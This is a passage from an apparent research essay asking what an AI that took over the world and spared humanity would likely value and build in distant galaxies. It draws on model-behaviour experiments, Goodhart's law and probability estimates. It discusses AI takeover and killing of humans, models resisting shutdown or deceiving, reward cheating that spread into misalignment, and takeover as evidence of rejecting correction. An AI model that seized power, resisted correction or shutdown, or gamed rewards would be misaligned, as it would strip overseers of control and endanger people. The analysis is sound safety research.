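|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Nature, apart from animals | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

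Both changes also strengthened the models' professed belief in God and the supernatural. They moved the models' answers to 95 social survey questions, on subjects such as religion, hope and personal freedom, closer to people's answers. For example, the ordinary models leaned strongly against belief in life after death, while the models with the added direction leaned towards it almost as much as people do.

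These links between beliefs fit the idea that a model absorbs human attitudes in clusters. But safety training seems to have made the models attribute less mind to animals while hardly changing how they view humans. An AI with the same pattern could take human minds seriously and dismiss most others, so its care would extend to few beings besides us. With the added direction, the models also attributed far more mind to technology than people do, so the direction did not make them more humanlike in every way.

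*Consciousness Cluster* describes a similar grouping in GPT-4.1. After being trained to claim that it is conscious, the model tended to favour protecting AIs from shutdown, surveillance and manipulation, though nobody had trained it on those subjects. The essay leaves open whether the same preferences go together in other models. These attitudes are humanlike, since most people object to being killed, spied on or manipulated. They might also give an AI a reason to take power from the humans who could shut it down. An AI could therefore want humanlike things for itself without sharing our views about what else is worth creating.

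### When kindness has a price

Much of this evidence comes from models' answers to questions. An AI that spares humanity has to act on its concern and give something up, and the values models act on can differ a great deal from those they state.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 leading models on booking outings for customers who said nothing about animals. One customer, for example, wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Choosing at random would have avoided harmful options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 avoided them only 19% of the time. The researchers made the harmful outing the closest match to each request, so the models may have been trying to satisfy the customer rather than ignoring the animals.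 When the instructions described the travel company as one that cared about people, animals and places, the rate of avoiding harmful options rose by an average of 48 percentage points.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests a choice closer to the one an AI would face after a takeover. In this game, nine models drove tractors to bring in a harvest. Whenever an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, usually for two units of fuel. That was about 1% of a full tank of 208 units, and no tractor ever ran out. As a share of available resources, the detour took about 10 million times as much as sparing humanity would if that required a billionth of cosmic resources.

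When their instructions included acting morally, five of the six models that reasoned before answering killed fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Without that part, all six killed more than 84%. The instructions did not define morality or say that animals mattered. The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls.

Merely mentioning morality made most of these models spare pigs and chickens, so they evidently have a concept of morality that covers much more than the word itself. This fits the claim that models learn human moral ideas together. But those ideas had little influence on what the models did until someone asked them to act morally. After a takeover, nobody would be in a position to ask, so the outcome would depend on how the AI behaved without a reminder, and the tractor results are discouraging on that point.

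Even the moral instructions were easy to disrupt. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised the share of animals killed from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A neutral passage of the same length made no difference.

Some of the animals survived for reasons other than compassion. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided nearly all the animals, but it also avoided hay bales, explaining in its messages that it did not want to damage them. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which Brazilek and colleagues interpret as protection of the farmer's property. Someone who saw only the surviving pigs could easily have mistaken that motive for compassion. Brazilek and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which models, when writing about harm to animals, were more willing to justify it for farmed animals than for others, which is roughly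 the reverse of how these models drove.

Acting kindly in one setting did not reliably predict acting kindly in another. Of the four models that took both the travel and the tractor tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at booking humane trips and the worst at avoiding animals while operating a tractor. If concern for animals varies this much between tasks, it is hard to be confident that an AI's treatment of humans would predict what it did with distant galaxies. But these models were carrying out short tasks for other people, while an AI that had taken over the world would presumably pursue its own goals, which might be more consistent.

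### If reward replaces imitation

Every model in these experiments began by imitating human writing, so it is no surprise that some of its values are grouped as they are in people. Future systems may learn less from imitation and more from reinforcement learning, which rewards them for getting results. Developers want AIs that can pursue a goal for months and discover things no human knows, and imitating people can teach only part of that.

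One argument that a superintelligence would be ruthless is that caring about others often gets in the way of finishing a task, so training that rewards only results would tend to remove it. On this view, today's chatbots are decent because they imitate people, and their decency would not last as reward became a larger part of their training. An AI would care about others only if someone had worked out how to make it care.

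One objection is that people also learn from reward, and most are not ruthless. A defender of the argument can answer that human brains find other people's approval rewarding and their pain unpleasant, and that an AI's rewards for writing software or winning contracts would include nothing similar. A stronger objection is that reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate people. To make the model ruthless, this training would have to eliminate the human values already there, and it might leave any that did not interfere with the task.

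Experiments have not settled how much reward erodes such values. Seawell and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reduced their models' compassion for animals even more than ordinary fine-tuning did, with less than a third as many examples. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that fine-tuning, but not reinforcement learning, greatly reduced compassion. Both teams used a similar automatic judge to reward helpful answers and worked with small Llama models. Neither team rewarded a model for pursuing a long project in the world, which is the kind of training the argument is about.

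There is also some evidence that reward can change many values at once. Domingues and colleagues cite studies in which models that learned to cheat for reward became misaligned in other ways too. Reinforcement learning seems to have acted on links between values that the models had already formed in earlier training. A system that had hardly imitated people might not have those links.

If reward became the main influence on an AI, the AI would be less likely to care about humans, and any care it had would be less likely to come with our other values. If we knew that such an AI did care about us, we should suspect that imitation had influenced it more than we thought and had given it other human values too.

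### Familiar behaviour from strange drives

An AI could also behave much like a decent person for reasons that no person has. Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that a better understanding of current models would reveal strange motives that happen to produce familiar behaviour in most of the situations we have seen. He compares these models to image-recognition programs, which have learned to sort pictures roughly as we do, but by a different method. Such a program can identify cats reliably enough to be useful, yet small changes that would not fool a person can make it badly misidentify a picture.

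Emergent misalignment may be an example of this strangeness. Few people would start recommending murder after copying out lists that contained 666, although the persona explanation makes the effect sound fairly human, since a saboteur might well hold other nasty opinions. Rao and colleagues also cite a study in which training on aesthetic preferences was enough to cause misalignment. The connections between a model's values may reflect associations between words, and only partly match the connections in a person. Finding one humanlike value in an AI would then tell us that it had others, but they might be an odd selection.

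Carlsmith thinks there is also good evidence on the other side. When current models deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly seem to do so for understandable reasons, such as finishing a task, being helpful or playing a recognizable character. He had not yet seen especially worrying cases of an AI rebelling to pursue a truly alien goal, though he warned that this could change fast. He also complains that people who treat each strange failure as evidence of alien motives tend to ignore the many times models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

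Carlsmith is less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares mainly because he thinks an AI with strange motives could still be safe. It would only need to refuse opportunities to go rogue, and a strange motive might make it refuse as reliably as a human motive would, just as an image program can recognize cats without processing images as we do. But an AI that has taken over the world has already failed to refuse. Carlsmith accepts that if an AI pursues long-term goals that are not exactly right hard enough, the result will be roughly worthless by human standards. So his reasons for optimism about safety do not extend to what a conquering AI would build in distant galaxies.

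The human writing that models learn from contains countless examples of treating people decently, but only speculation about how to design a galaxy. Strange drives would therefore be more likely to produce humanlike results on Earth than elsewhere. An AI might spare us and look after us much as a kind person would, then build things in other galaxies that no human would have wanted.

### What an AI could change in itself

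In these experiments, researchers gave models at most a short course of extra training. A superintelligence might examine its goals for much longer and change them deliberately. Habryka's doubt about whether kindness would survive reflection applies to each value in a bundle, and some may be more likely to survive than others. A model that drives around a pig but over a boar could resolve the inconsistency by sparing both animals or neither, just as Soares's AI that is nice only in front of a smiling human could resolve its own either way.

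Self-editing could also separate values that training had joined. Researchers can already change a model's behaviour on many subjects by removing a single internal direction. A superintelligence that understood its own workings could presumably make more precise changes. If it wanted to keep its concern for humans but regarded its taste for human music as a side effect of training, it could delete only the taste. It might also delete its concern for humans and keep the taste for their music.

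## What partly humanlike values would be worth on a cosmic scale

An AI that spared humanity because it shared some human values might still fill its galaxies with little of value. That would depend on which human values it lacked, just as a hotel can be very good without a swimming pool but not without a roof.

Imagine scoring a galaxy on ten components of value, such as happiness, knowledge, friendship and beauty, each from 0 to 1. An AI provides nine of them in full and leaves out the tenth. If the components simply add up, we can take their average, which is 0.9. If each is worth something only when the others are present, it makes more sense to multiply them, and the score is 0. The two methods also disagree about other kinds of overlap:

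| What the AI provides | Averaged | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Nine components in full, one missing | 0.9 | 0 |
| All ten at 90% | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Five in full, five missing | 0.5 | 0 |
| All ten at 50% | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Other values could probably make up for the loss of some human values, but not all of them. Music and painting could make up for a lack of sculpture. But if jokes and friendships are worth nothing unless someone experiences them, nothing could make up for a lack of consciousness. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, argues that even a society free of today's obvious evils could lose most of its potential value through a single lasting moral mistake.

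The way values combine also affects how much we would learn from finding one humanlike value in an AI. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of having each of the ten components, independently of the others. The expected average is 0.5 and the expected product is about 0.001. If we then learn that it has one of the ten, the average rises to 0.55 and the product to 0.002, which is still tiny. Suppose instead that the AI has either all ten components or none, with equal probability. Finding one would show that it had them all, and the expected product would double from 0.5 to 1. The experiments on language models suggest something in between, where values tend to come together but often with gaps, which could be disastrous if values multiply.

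### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky made the best-known argument that losing one value could ruin the rest. In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), he argued that the future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it reliably inherited human morality in detail.

One of his examples is boredom. An AI that values almost everything we do but doesn't mind repetition might work out the single best experience and replay it throughout the universe forever. Another AI might care about the feelings people enjoy, but not about what causes them. It could fill the galaxies with minds that felt as if they had just made a great discovery or fallen in love, when they had done neither. A third might make real discoveries without anyone being conscious of them.

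In a related essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness first among human qualities and says losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value. But he adds that we might want to be friends with aliens who had just these three. An AI that spared us because it cared about us would presumably have some form of sympathy. On Yudkowsky's view, the galaxies it controlled could still be nearly worthless if it lacked boredom or consciousness.

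Yudkowsky doubts that every intelligent mind would get bored, because he thinks most possible AIs would explore only as much as was useful, then repeat the best option they had found. A critic on LessWrong replied that parrots and dogs suffer from boredom, while spiders and sea urchins apparently don't. The critic thought that animals need boredom when they have to keep learning in a changing world, so minds that had to compete with one another would keep it. But this argument depends on continued competition, and an AI that had taken over the world might have no competitors for a very long time.

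Some people would see value in Yudkowsky's examples. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith mentions friends who would be content with a universe that repeated the best experience forever, or with one full of people enjoying pleasant illusions. By Yudkowsky's standards, these friends would destroy nearly all value if they ran the universe. The value of the galaxies an AI controls therefore depends partly on which humans are judging them.

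### Searching too hard

Carlsmith sketches the best general argument he has found for why a small difference in values would matter so much, though he does not fully endorse it. Two sets of values can agree about all the familiar cases, such as whether to steal from the poor. But a superintelligence would search a much larger range of possibilities for whatever scored highest by its own values, and among these stranger possibilities the two sets might not agree at all. The AI's favourite arrangement of matter would then be worth about as much to us as a random one, which is almost nothing.

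To illustrate this, Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share the same track for many stops, so it doesn't matter which train you take. Then the lines split, and one train goes to Richmond while another goes to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Alexander thinks moral systems are similar. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity, but if they pursued their principles to the extreme, they would build very different universes.

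Carlsmith points out that this argument has no obvious limit. Two people who both wanted to fill the universe with happiness might have slightly different ideas of what happiness is. If any small difference ruined the outcome, each would regard the other's universe as worthless. Even your own values might change slightly after you read a book, so you could not trust your future self with the universe either. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, because he thinks a great many humans would create a universe far better than one full of paperclips.

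If he is right, something keeps small differences between humans' values from being disastrous, and it might do the same for the differences between our values and those of an AI that had absorbed many of them. People might come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Or their selfish desires might have diminishing returns, so that once these were satisfied, people would devote most of their resources to broader goals they shared. Carlsmith calls both assumptions convenient and says they still need evidence. He also asks whether an AI's values could have diminishing returns in the same way, as they might if it cared about us but kept only one Earth for humans.

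Some differences between an AI's values and a person's are harmless even when the AI pursues its goals to the limit. A person who wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied by an AI that wanted as many as possible. But an AI that stopped at one paperclip would disappoint a person who wanted as many as possible.

### What the mathematics can settle

Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being useful when people try too hard to maximize it. Mathematicians have worked out some of the conditions under which it holds.

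Suppose an employer chooses staff by a test score that is the sum of ability and luck. If both follow the same bell curve, candidates who score 10 points above average will, on average, be 5 points above average in ability. Choosing the highest scorer works reasonably well, however many people apply. Now suppose one test in a thousand contains a clerical error that adds 1,000 points. With enough applicants, the highest scores will all come from clerical errors and will not indicate ability. If careless candidates cause most of the errors, the highest scorers will be worse than average.

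In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the true goal are. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which excessive optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which pursuing the measure remains useful because extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors.

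A slightly wrong goal doesn't always lead to disaster. For an AI with partly humanlike values, the outcome depends largely on how often it would wildly overrate something worthless, which nobody knows. Even a very rare error could lead to disaster, because an AI searching for the outcome it rates highest would be likely to find the thing it overrates.

Leaving something out of a goal entirely is a different kind of mistake. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a person who cares about several things, which compete for limited resources, and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. If the robot settles on a final state, everything omitted from its goal ends up at its lowest possible level, because the robot can always take a little more from the things it doesn't care about.

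"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares to at most 100. The best arrangement sets each at 5, for a total of 20. If the website pursues only revenue and quality, it will eventually set each of those at about 7.1 and let the other two fall as far as they can. If they can't fall below zero, the total is about 14.1, or 71% of the best possible. But if the total value were the product of the four instead of their sum, pursuing only revenue and quality would reduce it from 625 to zero.

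The website's users would still be worse off than at the start, because they began with plenty of diversity and well-being. An empty galaxy has neither, so an AI that filled it with two of the four things people wanted would improve it, at least if each thing adds value independently of the others, though the AI would miss the chance to do better.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under two conditions, pursuing any incomplete goal can eventually push total value below whatever level you choose. The neglected things must be able to fall low enough, and there must be no achievable gain elsewhere that makes up for letting them keep falling. If the second condition fails, an AI could pursue at least one incomplete goal without the total being certain to fall that far.

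This makes it important to know which human values are missing from an AI that would shape distant galaxies. Ignoring suffering could be worse than ignoring beauty, because an AI that ignores suffering could create enormous amounts of it, while the worst result of ignoring beauty is galaxies with no beauty in them.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates the minimum an AI would have to know about human preferences for its goals to be safe, assuming that the AI is extremely capable, has a fixed goal and cares only about outcomes. This minimum is the product of two numbers. The first grows with the amount of information needed to specify a single safe outcome. The second is one divided by the greatest chance that any particular outcome will turn out to be achievable. If describing a safe outcome takes a terabyte and only one outcome in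 a million is achievable, the designers would have to provide something like a million terabytes, because they would need to list a very large number of alternatives.

This would be bad news for anyone hoping that partial overlap is enough. But the main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Human values are related, so someone who knows that you love one Beethoven symphony can make a good guess about the rest. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of equally valuable outcomes, but they still assume that the value of one group gives no information about the value of another. If an AI could generalize as people do, it might need far less information.

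They also prove that an AI with a rough goal can do better than one that acts without any information, as long as it doesn't optimize too hard. So an AI with partly humanlike values might produce better galaxies if it aimed for good ones rather than the best possible.

### Learned values and missing nostrils

Yudkowsky's examples involve an AI that completely lacks some important value. Katja Grace, in *but exactly how complex and fragile*, argues that an AI that learned its values from examples would probably get them slightly wrong instead of leaving one out. Someone describing a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, but a machine-learning system that has seen many faces will include them. Its faces will have other small errors, but most will still look very much like faces. Grace thinks learned human values might likewise be close enough to produce a future we would recognize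 as a wonderful utopia, even if it wasn't the best one possible.

This AI would have all ten components at 90%, so its multiplied score would be 0.35, much better than zero. At 99% each, the score would be about 0.90.

A reader of Grace's essay objected that an AI trying to maximize the values it had learned would look for flaws in its own understanding of morality and exploit them. A system that can draw a convincing face might give its highest rating to a picture that doesn't look like a face. The face comparison is reassuring if the AI wants galaxies typical of what humans like, but much less so if it wants the galaxy with the highest possible score.

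Grace's other reason for hope is that people could correct AI systems that gradually became more influential. After a takeover, people could do this only if the AI let them.

### A lottery with a million values

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposed a simple model while arguing with Barnett about how bad it would be for an AI to replace human values with its own. He imagined a million values that someone using human moral concepts could have. In the model, humanity has a random selection of these, which happens to include Shah's own. He gave his values a weight of 1/1,000 under human control, which implies that humanity has a thousand values, all weighted equally.

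An unaligned AI randomly selects its values afresh from the same million. If it selects *S* values, the chance that Shah's are among them is *S*/1,000,000, and if they are, they get a weight of 1/*S*. Their expected weight is therefore 1/1,000,000, whatever *S* is. Shah's values do a thousand times better under human control, simply because they are already among the values that humans have.

Shah did not consider an AI that spared humanity, but the model extends easily to one. Suppose its decision to spare us shows that it drew its values from a more humanlike pool of only 10,000, which includes the value we care about. The same calculation gives that value an expected weight of 1/10,000. That is 100 times better than a draw from the million, but a tenth as good as human control. If weights corresponded to shares of four billion galaxies, the value we care about would get four million galaxies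 under human control, 400,000 from the AI with humanlike values and 4,000 from one that drew from the million.

If we were only 50% sure that the AI had used the smaller pool, the expected weight would be about 1/20,000. At 10%, it would be about 1/92,000. Even a small chance of humanlike values would therefore account for most of the expected weight. But if the AI's care for humans was narrow, the smaller pool could leave out the value we cared about. That value's weight would then be zero, and we would have been better off with the fresh draw.

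A value's weight can also differ from its share of the universe, since an AI with linear returns might give every galaxy to a single value. The model also treats values as completely separate, although someone who wants a universe full of music would presumably prefer one full of poetry to one full of paperclips.

Barnett objected that future generations of humans will also have values different from ours, yet few people think that ordinary births and deaths are destroying the future. Shah agreed that such changes could be bad, but he expected future humans to have more in common with him than an unaligned AI would, because they would share much more of his background.

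### Guesses from 10% to 90%

Greenblatt has guessed that a universe controlled by AIs that had taken over would be worth 10 to 30% as much as one controlled by humans, and that one controlled by aliens would be worth 50 to 90% as much. He considers a future good if he would approve of it after becoming much wiser and thinking about it for a very long time. He expects that thoughtful humans who did the same would agree with one another to a considerable extent. He thinks current training methods are likely to give AIs complicated and slightly broken values that lead to different conclusions. His main worry about aliens is that they might be sadistic or lack empathy.

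His figure for AIs applies only to those that take over. He expects better of AIs that have long-term goals but never seize power.

In another discussion, Greenblatt guessed that he would lose a factor of 5 to 20, compared with what he would ideally want, if other humans controlled the future, and a factor of 20 to 100 if unaligned AIs did. Comparing the low ends of the two ranges, and then the high ends, a future controlled by AIs would be worth about a quarter or a fifth as much as one controlled by humans, which fits his other estimate. By these guesses, even human control would achieve only 5 to 20% of the value he thinks possible, and AI control 1 to 5%.

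Greenblatt's estimate covers AI takeovers whether or not the AIs kill people. Suppose the average is 20% and half of all takeovers spare humanity. If the AIs that killed us built universes worth nothing, those that spared us would average 40%. If sparing us were unrelated to what the AIs built, both groups would average 20%. So on these assumptions, learning that an AI had spared us could at most double the expected value of its universe, unless the universes built by the AIs that killed us had negative value.

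Barnett gave rough figures, which he said he hadn't thought about much. Taking the value of aligned AI built now as 100%, he put unaligned AI built now at 15%, aligned AI built in a hundred years at 50%, and unaligned AI built then at 25%.

Barnett's 15% looks similar to Greenblatt's estimate but measures something different. Barnett gives a lot of weight to the people, communities and values that exist today, which is why he thinks a century's delay would lose so much. He should presumably rate an unaligned AI higher if it spared everyone alive, even if it made no better use of distant galaxies. He also uses "unaligned" for any AI that doesn't share human preferences, much as employees don't share all of their employer's. He expects such AIs to be mostly docile and well adapted to human culture, a description that doesn't easily fit an AI that has just taken over the world.

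Barnett found it bizarre to prefer aliens to AIs, because we train AIs on human writing and try to make them share our values, and neither would be true of aliens. Soares agrees with Greenblatt in preferring aliens, but his reason is that evolution shaped both them and us, which makes shared values more likely. He thinks a universe run by random aliens would be far worse than one run by humans, and one run by a random misaligned AI far worse still.

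These are personal guesses by people who have thought about the subject more than most, and none comes from a detailed calculation. These people disagree partly about what AIs will be like and partly about what matters.

### Minds that matter whatever they want

Barnett's deeper reason for doubting that unaligned AIs would waste the universe is that they could be conscious and enjoy achieving goals that seem pointless to us. A civilization of conscious paperclip lovers, for example, might be very happy. Barnett thinks a person's desire for a luxury watch is not obviously more important than an AI's desire for a paperclip. A utilitarian should count the satisfaction of both desires.

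This argument depends on whether such AIs would be conscious. Barnett thinks they probably would be. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, although our last common ancestor with them was a very simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. If octopuses are conscious, consciousness has evolved more than once. Barnett adds that most scientific theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and sophisticated AIs might process information in similar ways.

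Soares thinks human consciousness depended on accidents of evolution that AI training is unlikely to repeat. He is about 90% sure that if you made hundreds of unrelated superintelligences at random, fewer than 1% would be conscious.

Christiano thinks it is too easy to see AIs as our children, who will spread through the universe making their own strange kinds of art. He suggests that they might be just as much like companies. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe doing its own strange version of maximizing profit. This might have moral value, but he doesn't think that is obvious. He uses the comparison with companies to show how much our intuitions depend on the comparison we choose, and doesn't claim that this one is accurate either.

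Greenblatt objects that even if AIs were conscious while they made paperclips, their happiness would be a by-product, and someone who set out to create good lives could produce far more value from the same computing power. He therefore thinks any value created by accident would be negligible beside what people could create on purpose. Barnett answers that most humans don't want to fill the universe with happy minds. They want comfortable lives for themselves and their families, and many would rather leave wild places alone. An AI might even be more interested than we are in creating happy minds.

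If Barnett is right, an AI's galaxies could be valuable whether or not it spared us, so we would learn less about their value from its decision to spare us. If Greenblatt is right, their value depends almost entirely on whether the AI wants to create good lives, and kindness to the people already alive is at best indirect evidence that it does.

AIs that were conscious while they worked might also be unhappy. One reader of Barnett's argument pointed out that fear and stress might help intelligent minds do their jobs. An estimate that includes the pleasure of paperclip lovers should therefore also include any misery among the workers who make the paperclips.

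### When overlap makes things worse

An AI whose goals are almost right could produce far more suffering than one whose goals have nothing to do with us. An AI that was interested in humans might create many humanlike minds and not treat them well, while one that wanted only paperclips would have little reason to create any. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, calls the first outcome a near miss.

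An AI with partly humanlike values could cause suffering even without the human spite that Wei Dai worries it might also pick up. An AI that loved human stories might want real people as the characters, and good stories often include wars, betrayals and dead children. An AI that valued helping people might create people who always needed help. An AI curious about human psychology might run billions of experiments on conscious copies of us. Each of these AIs would have more in common with us than a paperclip maximizer would.

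The ten-component example can illustrate this too. Suppose an AI provides nine components in full but, instead of leaving out happiness, fills the galaxy with misery, which scores −1. The average is still 0.8, which seems far too generous. The product is −1, which fits what many people would say, since miserable people aren't better off for being intelligent, long-lived and numerous. Multiplying the scores can give strange results in other cases, though, because two negative scores would cancel out.

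In comparing aliens with AIs, Soares thinks that the more a mind's values overlap with ours, the more likely it is to produce either very good or very bad outcomes, because it is more likely to affect things we care about. Aliens could therefore be worse than AIs on average, but he guesses that they would be better and that even moderately bad outcomes would be fairly rare. He puts the chance that anyone would deliberately make the universe as bad as possible at about zero.

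Whether an AI's overlap with human values is good news depends on how bad the worst outcomes would be. Suppose an AI with partly humanlike values has a 20% chance of filling its galaxies with good lives and a 1% chance of filling them with suffering, while an AI without such values would build something neither good nor bad. The first AI is the better one to have in charge as long as a galaxy of suffering is less than 20 times as bad as a galaxy of good lives is good. Many people would accept that it is, but someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters much more than creating happiness would not, and might prefer the second AI.

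Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering wouldn't consider human values fragile in Yudkowsky's sense. A universe of paperclips or bare rock would contain no suffering, so almost any goal would be acceptable as long as the AI had no interest in creating minds that could suffer. If an AI spared humanity because it found people fascinating, this person would have reason to worry that it might create such minds, unless distant traders offered it enough to give up the worst of its plans.

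## How far sparing should shift the odds, and which details would tell motives apart

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them after a takeover, with probability *t*. This probability mostly determines how much the survivors should change their minds about what the AI would build elsewhere.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that the AI has broad humanlike values, a 15% chance that its care for humans is narrow, and a 65% chance that it is indifferent. Suppose also that either kind of caring AI would spare humanity 90% of the time. An indifferent AI would spare us with probability *t*, whether in exchange for something, as insurance or because it needs us.

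Suppose there are 10,000 takeovers and *t* is 0.75. AIs with broad values carry out 2,000 of them and spare humanity in 1,800. AIs with narrow care spare it in 1,350 of 1,500, and indifferent AIs in 4,875 of 6,500. Humanity therefore survives 8,025 times, and the AI has broad values in 22% of those cases. The chance was 20% before the takeover, so the survivors have learned almost nothing about whether the AI has broad values. If *t* is only 0.05, indifferent AIs spare humanity 325 times, humanity survives 3,475 times, and the chance of broad values rises to 52%.

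To see how this affects the expected value of the universe, suppose an AI with broad values would make the universe 0.3 times as valuable as humans would (the top of Greenblatt's range for AIs that take over), and any other AI would make it 0.02 times as valuable.

| What people know | Broad values | Narrow care | Indifferent | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that an AI took over | 20% | 15% | 65% | 0.076 |
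| It spared humanity, *t* = 0.75 | 22% | 17% | 61% | 0.083 |
| It spared humanity, *t* = 0.05 | 52% | 39% | 9% | 0.165 |
| It killed everyone, *t* = 0.75 | 10% | 8% | 82% | 0.048 |
| It killed everyone, *t* = 0.05 | 3% | 2% | 95% | 0.029 |

When *t* is high, almost any AI would spare us, so an outside observer would learn more from our deaths than from our survival. The observer would halve their estimate of the chance that the AI has broad values if we died, and raise it by a tenth if we survived.

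In this example, an AI with broad values and one with narrow care are equally likely to spare us, so being spared doesn't help tell them apart. Broad values start out four-thirds as likely as narrow care, and that ratio stays the same in every row. So even if an indifferent AI would never spare anyone, the chance of broad values could rise only to four in seven, or 57%.

The expected value also depends heavily on the 0.3. If the AI's broad values lacked something essential, its sparing us would be evidence about its motives but not about the value of its galaxies.

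### What people have guessed

The 20% and 15% add up to 35%. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt gives this as the chance that AIs would care enough to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep humans alive. On Ord's figures, a delay of about six months would use that share of their resources. Greenblatt had earlier put the chance at roughly 50%.

Greenblatt estimated about a 75% chance that trade would lead an AI to spare us, if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody else offers it more for some other outcome. Because those conditions may not hold, someone who accepts his estimate should use a *t* below 0.75. If there is a 60% chance that the AI takes such trades seriously and an 80% chance that nobody outbids our rescuers, *t* is 0.36, and being spared raises the chance of broad values from 20% to 33%.

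Greenblatt thinks the second condition would probably hold, because he would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans about as bad as killing them. He also finds it plausible that the AI would be clever enough to trade with distant agents before its industry had grown enough to kill us. When someone asked how much of his hope for a slightly caring AI came from trade and how much from real kindness, he guessed 60% and 40%, but said he didn't really know. If 40% of the AIs that spared us did so out of kindness, and we divide those between broad and narrow care as before, about 23% of the AIs that spared us would have broad values.

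Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, gave lower figures in the same discussion. He thought the chance that an AI would spare us because it was nice should be no more than about 25%, and his own estimate was much lower. He thought even 10% was too high for the chance that trade would let us straightforwardly survive, because the AI's trading partners might want many different things, and some might prefer humans in storage to humans living freely.

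Suppose we take Arnold's upper limits, 25% for care and 10% for *t*, and again divide the caring AIs four to three between broad and narrow values. The chance of broad values would start at 14% and rise to 43% if humanity survived. With Greenblatt's 35% and 75%, without the conditions, it would rise from 20% to 22%. So after being spared, someone using Arnold's more pessimistic numbers would be about twice as confident that the AI had broad values as someone using Greenblatt's, who would have another good explanation for survival.

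However, people who are pessimistic about both care and trade do not always learn this much from being spared. The commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* who put the chance of care at only about 1% gave another 1% to a rescue by humans in other quantum branches, and 5 to 10% to a deal involving aliens. The commenter thought the deal would require a fair number of aliens to be kind in a very specific way, since they would have to be sad that humans no longer existed even if a trillion happy beings existed elsewhere. With care at 1% and *t* at 8%, being spared would raise the chance of broad values tenfold, but only from about 0.6% to 6%, and trade would still explain nearly every case of survival.

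All these calculations treat care and trade as unrelated. Arnold pointed out that Greenblatt's optimism about both seemed to depend on how natural niceness is, and Greenblatt agreed that the two had an underlying correlation. If humans turned out, on reflection, not to care at all about rescuing other humans, he would think both care and trade less likely.

This connection makes being spared somewhat better evidence of broad values. Suppose kindness is equally likely to be common or rare in the universe. If it is common, 60% of AIs care about us and *t* is 0.9. If it is rare, 10% care and *t* is 0.1. The average chance of care is still 35%, and the chance of broad values is still 20%. Being spared raises the chance of broad values to 33%, compared with 28% if we ignore the connection and use the average *t* of 0.5. Survivors would also have good reason to think they lived in a universe where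 kindness is common.

### What the takeover had already shown

Even before people learned whether the AI would spare them, its takeover would be evidence against its having good values. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) argues that this evidence is only moderate, because whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it accepts correction and respects laws and other people's property. Its long-term goals matter less, since an AI with excellent goals could also use the power to pursue them. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that the AI did not accept correction. Forethought adds that getting an AI to accept correction may be difficult for reasons that do not apply to giving it good values, so developers could fail at the first and succeed at the second.

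Suppose an AI without broad values is twice as likely to take over as one with them. A takeover would then lower the chance that the AI has broad values from, say, 33% to 20%. But an AI that rejects correction might be 50 times as likely to take over as one that accepts it. In that case, a takeover would lower the chance that the AI accepts correction from, say, 90% to 15%.

The 20% in the earlier example already accounts for the takeover. Anyone who starts from an estimate for AIs in general would need to lower it for the takeover before raising it for the sparing. People who think current AIs are very decent might be tempted to skip the first adjustment.

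Knowing how developers trained the AI could also change the starting point. Forethought expects AIs that work in counselling, care or education to get a lot of training in being kind, while those that work in engineering, logistics or research may get only a little. Much of the second group's training may take place in automated environments that reward finishing tasks, which could give these AIs drives such as a dislike of running late or doing unnecessary work. Forethought thinks AIs like these might waste large parts of the future, though it expects them to still create a lot of value. An AI that hated unnecessary work would be unlikely to delay its expansion by a month out of kindness, so if it did spare us, we should look harder for something it gained in return.

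### Killing in order to win

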